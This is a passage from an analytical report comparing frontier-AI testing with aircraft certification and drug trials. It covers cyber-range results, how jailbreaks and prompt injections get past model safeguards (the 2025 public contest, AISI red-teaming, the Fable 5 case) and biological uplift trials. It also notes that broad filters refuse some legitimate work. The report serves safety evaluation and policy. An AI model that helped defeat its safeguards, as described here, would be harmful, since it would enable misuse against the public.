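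The 4.7-month figure doesn't depend on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out. METR's separate tests of software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks, because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few measured human times for those.

Another problem is the token cap, which makes models comparable over time but lowers their scores unevenly. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with a cap below 30 million tokens.

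When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. For models from the previous year, the upward trend also became about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of a large budget. The 14-hour estimate is rough, since the longest task in the suite in May took an expert only 12 hours. But the direction is clear, so the original doubling times partly reflect AISI's choice of budget and probably understate recent progress.

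### Zero Energy

By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed both cyber ranges AISI was using. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the harder "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. AISI had already begun planning tougher tests. Its hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company with valuable research to protect.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, this range has strong security controls and no route planted by its designers. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps. The range's office, management and research systems are separate, its administrators work from a dedicated machine, and software on the computers watches for attacks. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the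 design and found no complete route to the target, and AISI expected no public model to solve it in 2026.

The model starts on a separate computer with standard hacking tools and no passwords. The testers tell it to obtain the hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator's account in the research network, and give it no further guidance.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the arithmetic behind the rule of three gives 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is at least 78%.

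The models had to do original research to get there. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would have ended that run about a thirtieth of the way through.

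Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards were off, as they should be in a test of ability. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. The software lacked the latest security updates. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems directly, although AISI had meant them to break into outer machines first. AISI plans to correct this and to test two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

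The largest gap is that the network's protective software ran but no human or AI responded to it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some idea of how much this could matter. It reports that Astra was better than Sol at finding flaws and attacking networks, but about equally good at avoiding detection (52% against 51%).

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That fairly describes the models, since a better scaffold, more tokens or a human partner could improve their results. But it is not a minimum success rate against real companies, whose networks are larger and messier and may have people watching them.

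### When models reach the top of the scale

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The success rate on this range is now of little use for measuring further progress.

Models now score close to the maximum on many tests, which testers then call saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles. A saturated test also makes models look more alike than they are. Astra scored 100% and Sol 94% on Irregular's small tasks in network attack, but the gap between them on Zero Energy was as large as possible.

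One possible reason is that small differences compound over a long task. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 94% of the time, and cannot retry, completes the whole task only 14% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 72%. Real agents can retry, so these numbers exaggerate the effect, but a gap of a few percentage points on short tasks can still become a large one on a long task.

Time horizons are also hard to estimate for the most capable models. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even under the 2.5-million cap, so its results set almost no upper limit on its horizon. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon.

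To continue measuring differences between models, testers can keep the cap low. This preserves a spread of scores, but the test increasingly measures efficiency rather than ability. They can also compare time and cost. GPT-6 Astra and its successor both had perfect scores on Zero Energy, but Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, so its successor was clearly more efficient. Or they can test models on real software, as OpenAI did with recent flaws in Chrome. Otherwise they must build harder tests, and models have lately been improving faster than testers can build them.

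### How aircraft makers test for certification

Aircraft makers also work up from small tests to large ones, but they start with a list of what the finished product must do. Paul Alp, an aviation lawyer who wrote the aviation case study for Microsoft's comparison of eight fields, describes four purposes of testing. Engineers test to develop the design, and then to verify that it works and is robust. They also test to show a regulator that the design complies with the rules, and to verify that the aircraft they have built matches the design, complies with the rules and is safe to operate.

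Aircraft testing starts with samples of material and single parts. Engineers then connect whole systems on a laboratory rig, such as the flight controls with their hydraulics and electronics. The rig tests let them find faults that could kill the crew in flight, with only some loss of time. Next they shake the complete aircraft on the ground to find the frequencies at which it vibrates, run the engines and taxi at increasing speeds. In flight, the pilots begin with gentle conditions and move in stages towards the limits of speed, height and weight.

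US regulations set part of this order. Before official flight tests can begin, the maker must show that the aircraft meets the structural rules, has passed the necessary ground tests and conforms to its design. The maker must also submit the results of its own test flights.

Each certification test checks a written requirement. For example, the rules for large airliners require that everyone on board can get out within 90 seconds using half of the exits, so the maker fills a cabin with volunteers and times their evacuation. Another rule covers water thrown up from a wet runway into the engines, so crews drive the aircraft through a long trough of water. For some requirements, Alp notes, makers can show compliance through analysis, inspection or earlier approvals instead of a test.

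The official flights resemble the company's own but are much more formal. According to Leeham News' *Bjorn's Corner*, the maker must get a detailed, written test plan approved before the flight and present inspection evidence that the test aircraft conforms to the design. For many tests, the crew must also follow agreed versions of the operating and maintenance manuals so that the conditions represent ordinary service. Once the maker has shown that an aircraft conforms, US rules forbid changing it before the regulator's test unless the regulator agrees.

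Like aircraft testing, AI testing moves roughly from parts to the whole, starting with small tasks, then cyber ranges, then real software. But engineers know what each aircraft part does in the design and how the parts combine. Testers have no comparable theory of how a model's skills combine to produce a successful attack, so nobody could have calculated Zero Energy's outcome from scores on small tasks.

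### A maker who benefits from a poor result

An aircraft passes its tests by performing well, so its maker has every reason to prepare it carefully. In a test for dangerous abilities, the reassuring result is that the model fails, and the easiest way to get that result is to give the model poor tools and a small budget. An AI developer could therefore win approval by testing lazily, at least for a while, which no aircraft maker could do. Several of the policies in METR's survey contain no commitment to drawing out a model's full ability.

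Developers do have reasons to try hard, since they want to know what they have built and other testers may embarrass them. But an aircraft maker has a stronger reason, because it cannot sell the aircraft otherwise.

### No complete list of requirements

An airliner has one purpose, and regulators have had about a century of accidents to learn from. Adams & Reese's *Microsoft Publishes Alp's White Paper on "Testing in Aircraft Design and Manufacturing"* (2025), a summary from Alp's law firm, describes how aircraft regulation developed. Governments regulated lightly at first, wrote detailed rules as hazards became clear, and now rely increasingly on standards that specify the required performance but not the method. Alp argues that this approach can readily transfer to other fields, including AI.

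Performance standards would suit AI better than detailed prescriptions because the technology changes so quickly, but somebody still has to state the required performance. Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model should and should never do, and the few statements that developers have written are vague. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, for example, refers to "hardened" targets. In September Irregular found that Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, while OpenAI's experts had it build working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. In December AISI described its own range as hardened, and Astra beat it every time. These results are consistent because the targets were different, whereas an aviation rule would define the target.

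CSIS suggests making the statements more precise. For each threat model, evaluators would also specify the resources attackers already have, then measure how much of the remaining difficulty the AI model removes. This could give testers something close to a requirement for each danger on the list.

Aviation has the same difficulty in certifying AI for use in aircraft. According to a 2024 FAA presentation, the traditional process for approving software has no requirements for training data or the learning process. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that, to win approval, developers must show that a system behaves predictably and responds properly to abnormal conditions, as well as performing well. Aviation has the most experience of tracing tests to requirements, but it has not yet found a way to do so for trained networks, even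 those with much narrower tasks than a frontier model's.

### The tested model and the released one

AI developers should find it easier than aircraft manufacturers to prove that the product they release matches the one that was tested. Each aircraft needs inspection because two of the same design always differ slightly, whereas copies of a model's weights can be identical. A developer could prove that they are by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file before testing and again at release.

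Evaluators often test an unfinished version of a model. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of that month. After reporting on one checkpoint of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer one and got stronger results, including the first completion of Cooling Tower. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. An aircraft maker that changed the design after the test flights would have to show that the results still applied.

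Even if the tested and released models have the same weights, customers use a product that also includes instructions, filters, tools and a token budget. Tests of raw ability, run without the filters, don't show how that product behaves. Singapore's institute, a member of the international network, has written on how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models.

A model's abilities also keep changing after release. Better tools or a larger budget can raise them with no change to the weights, as better tools did for GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows. AISI points out that as the price per token falls, more people can afford to use abilities that were once too expensive. CSIS therefore recommends that government agencies buying frontier systems require a new assessment after any material change in performance.

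In aviation, a manufacturer must get approval for a major change to a certified design, and an outside firm must get approval to install new equipment in someone else's aircraft. After an AI model is released, however, any customer can write a better scaffold, connect a new tool or pay for a longer run, and the original testers may never hear about it.

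## Attacks on safeguards, and testing structures to breaking point

A developer may release a model with a dangerous ability if it can reliably stop people from misusing it. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work, and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 on skills such as writing working attacks, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still has the stronger ability behind its filters, so its safety depends on how hard the filters are to get past. Capability evaluations can't measure this because they are run without the filters.

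A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests, so someone who has one can get help with every stage of a long project. Most serious safeguard tests look for universal jailbreaks.

### Designing a safeguard test

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) recommends five steps. First, the developer writes down what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what it is assuming. Second, it lists the safeguards it plans to use, including those that limit what a person can get out of the model, those that keep dangerous people from using it, and those that keep the other protections working over time. Third, it collects evidence that the safeguards work, and outsiders either gather part of that evidence or assess it. Fourth, it plans regular retests, since new jailbreaks keep appearing.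 Fifth, it decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will keep meeting it. AISI has also published an example of a safety case built on such tests.

Naming the attacker matters because a filter that stops a biology student with an ordinary account and a free weekend may not stop a state's hacking team. A red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, then tries to break through the safeguards. It often has advantages the real attacker would lack. When AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards, the company provided unreleased prototypes, its internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so the team could probe others separately. An outsider would probably need longer to find the same weaknesses.

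Testers can measure the result in expert hours, attempts or money. For some tests, OpenAI uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers, and reports how often the model withstands every one of a given number of attempts. This is a much stricter measure than an average refusal rate. If each attempt were independent and had the same chance of success, an attacker would get through at least once in ten attempts 59% of the time, even at Astra's score of 91.5% in OpenAI's hacking tests.

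OpenAI also tests whether instructions planted in outside material can divert an agent from its task. With Astra, the share of these attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. By the same arithmetic, if attempts are independent, this small improvement cuts the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 98% to 19%. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance is 88%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so these figures probably understate the risk.

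### The public challenge of 2025

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI hosted a public contest sponsored by AISI and several AI companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their operators' rules. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and a definition of success. They ran these on 22 models without telling participants which was which, and offered $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts heard appeals.

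More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29, and participants beat every model repeatedly. The successful attacks were also reusable. The organisers selected 4,700 of them and replayed them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. One attempt at each forbidden behaviour elicited 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts at each elicited nearly all of them on most models.

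More capable models were not reliably harder to beat. AISI calculates that differences in capability account for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), and thinks the effort a developer puts into its defences matters much more. But the contest doesn't show how strong the best defences are, because the models are from early 2025 and many scenarios concerned everyday rules, such as keeping customer data private, which developers defend less heavily than rules about weapons.

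### How long the strongest safeguards hold

AISI's own red team tested safeguards against biological misuse, a heavily defended area, on two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes by finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public. Getting past the second model's safeguards required a new jailbreak and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it obtained from jailbroken models were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

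Results from 2026 are mixed. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. Before Fable 5's release, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on it in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws, and found no universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. The two figures aren't comparable, because bounty hunters may have less skill and inside information than AISI's team.

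In July the non-profit FAR.AI compared four models under identical conditions. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes how FAR.AI's software combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks per model. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology. Finding a universal attack cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which put the cost above $14,200.

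By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attacks means that at most about 0.3% of attacks assembled the same way would be universal. The bound does not cover techniques outside the set, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) acknowledges that FAR.AI held some attacks back. That caveat was justified, because five days later Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had obtained help with cyberattacks from Sol, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026).

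Safeguards also vary in strength within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. If one model refuses, an attacker can try another, so protection depends heavily on the most weakly safeguarded model that is capable enough for the attacker's purpose.

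### The 1.5 rule for aircraft structures

Aircraft engineers start with the limit load, the greatest load they expect a structure to meet in service. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Factor of safety*, worded this way since 1970, generally requires an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times that load, called the ultimate load. SKYbrary's *Ultimate Load*, which summarises the matching European rule, adds that the structure must normally hold this load for at least three seconds. To test a wing, engineers mount it in a rig and bend it with hydraulic jacks. According to the FAA's *Harmonization of Airworthiness Standards*, makers must carry out strength tests unless they have shown that analysis alone is reliable.

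The factor of 1.5 is informative because engineers can measure both the load and the strength, in the same units. They calculate the loads that gusts, manoeuvres and landings put on the aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires them to check their method against measurements in flight, unless they can show it is reliable. The margin allows for familiar errors, such as a gust slightly stronger than any on record or a slightly weak batch of metal.

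The loads also don't depend on the result of the test. Gusts don't get stronger when engineers build a stronger wing.

### A margin against people who learn

A developer could not show that its safeguards would withstand 1.5 times the greatest effort any attacker would make, because nobody can calculate that effort. A red team could estimate the strength of the safeguards, perhaps as seven expert hours, although Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric". But the effort attackers might make has no physical limit, grows as the model becomes more useful to criminals, and adds up across people. If each participant in the 2025 contest had spent one hour on the same safeguard, the total would have been almost 300 times the seven hours AISI needed. Most of them would have been less skilled than AISI's experts and would have repeated one another's work, but only one would have had to succeed.

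Seven hours is also only the time taken to find the first jailbreak. Once somebody has published one, the next attacker may need much less time, as AISI's ten-minute result shows. Attacks also improve, and Davies says that his team has developed more sophisticated ones each time defenders have made progress. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so work that once took experts hours may come to take mostly computing time.

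A safety margin of 1.5 on expert hours would therefore mean very little. Using testers with more skill and access than the expected attackers provides a better margin. If experts with inside access fail to break a safeguard, a novice with an ordinary account will probably fail too, at least until someone publishes a method.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" differently, for the many probably harmless requests that its filters deliberately block so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still obtains nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. On 12 June, three days after the model's release, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic then found that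 every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration, and concluded that the jailbreak had reached only into the safety margin.

That was the company's judgment of its own product, which it wanted to put back on sale. A safety margin is still a sound idea for narrow jailbreaks, because it makes a small failure less likely to be harmful. A universal jailbreak gets past the whole margin at once. The margin also makes the model refuse some of its users' legitimate work.

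Time can also serve as a margin. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall quickly, so safeguards on today's best models can't permanently keep that ability from criminals. AISI argues that safeguards can still delay when the ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare.

### Repeated testing and rapid repair

Software companies expect their programs to have flaws when they are released. They keep testing, take reports from outsiders, fix the worst problems first and test again. Safeguards seem to improve in the same way. AISI credits the progress in biology safeguards to additional layers of defence and to developers' efforts to find universal jailbreaks and fix them quickly. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacking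 model that had not supplied any training data, which helps show whether Astra had learned to resist more than known attacks.

Fixing jailbreaks quickly requires some agreement on which ones are urgent. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to obtain. The score changes as other tools improve. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that made a model find the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

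Developers also need to hear about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report them, and that both companies' programmes for reporting jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons require broad secrecy agreements. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has taken reports of software flaws and coordinated repairs since 1988.

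The comparison with software has limits. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so reporting programmes are the wrong solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic accepts that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by adding a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

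Fixes to safeguards also need testing. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

A wing test remains valid as long as the design stays the same, but a safeguard test, like other security tests, describes one configuration on one date. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, says there is no agreed way yet to judge whether that result is good enough. It recommends that developers publish comparable results for each major version of the product, including how often the safeguards block harmless requests, and explain how they reassess the safeguards after new findings.

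It also means accepting that some attackers will succeed before the repair. If a new universal jailbreak appeared every two months, and the developer took three days to discover and fix it, the model would be open to misuse about 5% of the time. That may be tolerable for small frauds, but it is much harder to accept for biological weapons, because a repair can't take back instructions that someone has already copied. Developers therefore have more reason to start with a large safety margin in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and narrowed it over the following weeks. It says the alternative was delaying general access by weeks or months.

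Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot repair the safeguards, because it cannot update the copies people have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the monitoring. One possible protection is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well on open protein models, but that further training might undo it.

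## Trials with people, and drug trials

The more a model would help someone who wants to do harm, the stronger its safeguards need to be. Testers can't measure that help by testing the model alone, because a person has to ask it the right questions, notice its mistakes and carry out its advice. Uplift trials therefore test the person and the model together. The best-known ones concern biological weapons, and their design comes from medicine.

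### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Everyone attempts the same task, and graders score the results without knowing which group each came from. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in qualities nobody measured, such as persistence, so if one group does better by more than luck would explain, the model is the likely cause.

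Researchers often report the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it. They add a 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably consistent with the data. If the interval includes 1, the trial hasn't shown whether the model helps.

Anthropic compares its model with the internet because that is the easiest alternative to access. A model that only repeated search results could answer many dangerous questions correctly and still give no uplift.

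People may also fail to use everything a model can do. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores on a test of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, and novices using models scored 28%. The latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61%. Some of that gap may be because the models working alone were newer, but the novices probably also missed much of what their models could do.

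### From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4. All the participants answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and specialists graded the answers blind on a ten-point scale. GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, which may partly explain why they gained more. GPT-4 is now many generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest, but later trials kept much of the design.

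A trial in 2025 contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. *Claude 4*, an online primer on the models, reports an average score of 25% for the control group and 63% for people using Opus 4, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic judged this close enough to its limit for acceptable risk, 2.8, to matter. The smaller Sonnet 4 had a ratio of 1.70, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

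Anthropic was right to be cautious, because the trial could not show which side of the limit Opus 4 was on. The primer gives both scores as plus or minus 13 points. If those are margins of error, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.3. A ratio is also an awkward limit, because scores cannot exceed 100%. If the control group had scored 40%, the ratio could not have exceeded 2.5, however much the model helped.

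### The laboratory trial with novices

People with a good written plan may still be unable to carry out the experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a real laboratory, which the non-profit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but received instruction only in safety. The 77 people in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, with safety filters off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76.

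Four people in the model group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter of the control group's, or raised it to more than two and a half times that rate.

There were signs of a modest benefit. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and at nearly every intermediate step, more of its members succeeded. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

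People without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those who had one came to think it had helped less. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes part of the result to poor planning, whereas many readers had concluded that laboratory work depends on skills that nobody can learn from text. The team, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, reread the model group's transcripts and notebooks for a task that began with planning at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as making the right material choices, but only 29 took a workable approach into the laboratory, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41%, instead of 21%, although those who planned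 badly might also have failed at the bench. The models had often given wrong advice, and hands-on skill was a smaller barrier than the headline result suggested. The team also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial is poor evidence about today's models.

### Newer trials and different control groups

The novices began with models such as Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. By September 2026 Anthropic alone had released Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size on any of these later models.

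In April 2026 Anthropic reported a written trial of Mythos Preview in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol. Graders checked for 18 errors, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, and the ten using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Mythos Preview users did significantly better than the control group, which had only six people. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the Mythos Preview group's average was well above the 1.8 errors that Anthropic would have treated as notable. The model working alone averaged 4.0 errors over five runs. If a model does as well without a biologist, a trial that measures how much it helps biologists may miss part of the danger.

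In September, Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could make up for missing expertise. Five teams used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant specialists and three had general microbiologists. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Their opinion can't replace a control group, because the novices without models may have misjudged what they were missing. Anthropic concluded from its wider set of tests that the model may have crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons.

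Two November trials gave every participant an AI model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small written trial that compared the company's Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing model. The result was not statistically significant. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot outside biology, in which people had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in the full eight.

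Comparing a new model with older ones measures how much danger the new model adds. That is useful for a release decision, since withholding a model does little good if criminals already have an equivalent. But each model in a series could pass by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, with no limit on the total increase. Using a control group that has the internet but no AI models avoids this problem.

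### How drug trials developed

American law once let companies sell drugs without testing them first. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid that it had never tested for safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring makers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it.

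Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking for better safety evidence. In 1962 Congress required makers to prove through well-controlled studies that their drugs worked, in addition to proving that they were safe.

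A drug company now starts with laboratory and animal tests, usually in a rodent and one other species, to look for toxic effects and choose a safe first dose for people. US law has allowed alternatives to animal tests since 2022. If the FDA doesn't object, three phases of human trials follow.

| Phase | Typical number of people | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, usually healthy | Find harmful effects and a safe dose |
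| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Look for signs that the drug works, and for side effects |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Establish whether it works, usually against a control group |

The control group takes a placebo (a dummy treatment) or the best existing drug. Where possible, neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what. Before the results are in, the company must choose the trial's primary endpoint, the main outcome on which it will judge the drug, such as survival after two years. If a company measured 20 independent outcomes of a useless drug and chose the best one afterwards, it would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one result that was significant at the 5% level.

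In Microsoft's podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation* (2025), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, says the agency approves a drug for a particular disease, dose, frequency and way of taking it. The trials show how the benefit changes with the dose and where it levels off. A company that wants to sell the drug for another disease needs more evidence.

### How many people a trial needs

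Phase 3 trials are large because small ones miss real effects. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task without a model and 10% succeed with it. For 80% power, using the usual 5% standard of significance, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

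Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the desired power. For rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group and 860 in all. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% would take fewer than 50 people per group.

Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks proved much harder than expected. At the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

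The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026). At the same cost per person, a trial with 860 people would cost about $11 million, though it would probably cost less because many of the costs are fixed. Leading AI developers could easily afford this. METR thinks people who can run such trials are scarcer than money. The actual trial took a team of four more than a year.

### Where uplift trials differ from drug trials

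Uplift trials have borrowed random assignment and blind grading from drug trials, and the best ones also fix their endpoints in advance. Active Site registered its main outcome before its trial began. It lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before the analysts knew who had been in which group. It could not hide from the volunteers whether they had a model, because there is no convincing placebo for a chatbot.

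A drug maker must find an effect to win approval, so it has a reason to run a trial large enough to detect one. As with other tests for dangerous abilities, an AI developer benefits when a trial finds no effect, and a small trial is more likely to miss one. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 shows that a developer can act on uncertain evidence, but nothing required Anthropic to do so.

When testing whether a drug does harm, medicine deals with this problem by requiring the maker to show that any added risk is small. The FDA set such a rule in 2008 for heart trouble caused by new diabetes drugs. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. A small trial fails such a test because its interval is wide. If AI developers had to show that a model did not double a 5% success rate, they would need about 620 people per group for an 80% chance of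 passing, assuming the model truly had no effect. The novice trial, with an upper end of 2.62, would not have passed.

Uplift trials also depend on stand-in tasks. Drug regulators sometimes accept a surrogate endpoint, such as a shrinking tumour, because waiting to see who survives would take too long. Carpenter stresses that this works only if the surrogate reliably predicts the outcome that matters, and that it calls for follow-up. Researchers can check whether patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but they cannot ethically check whether people who did well on a stand-in task would go on to make a weapon.

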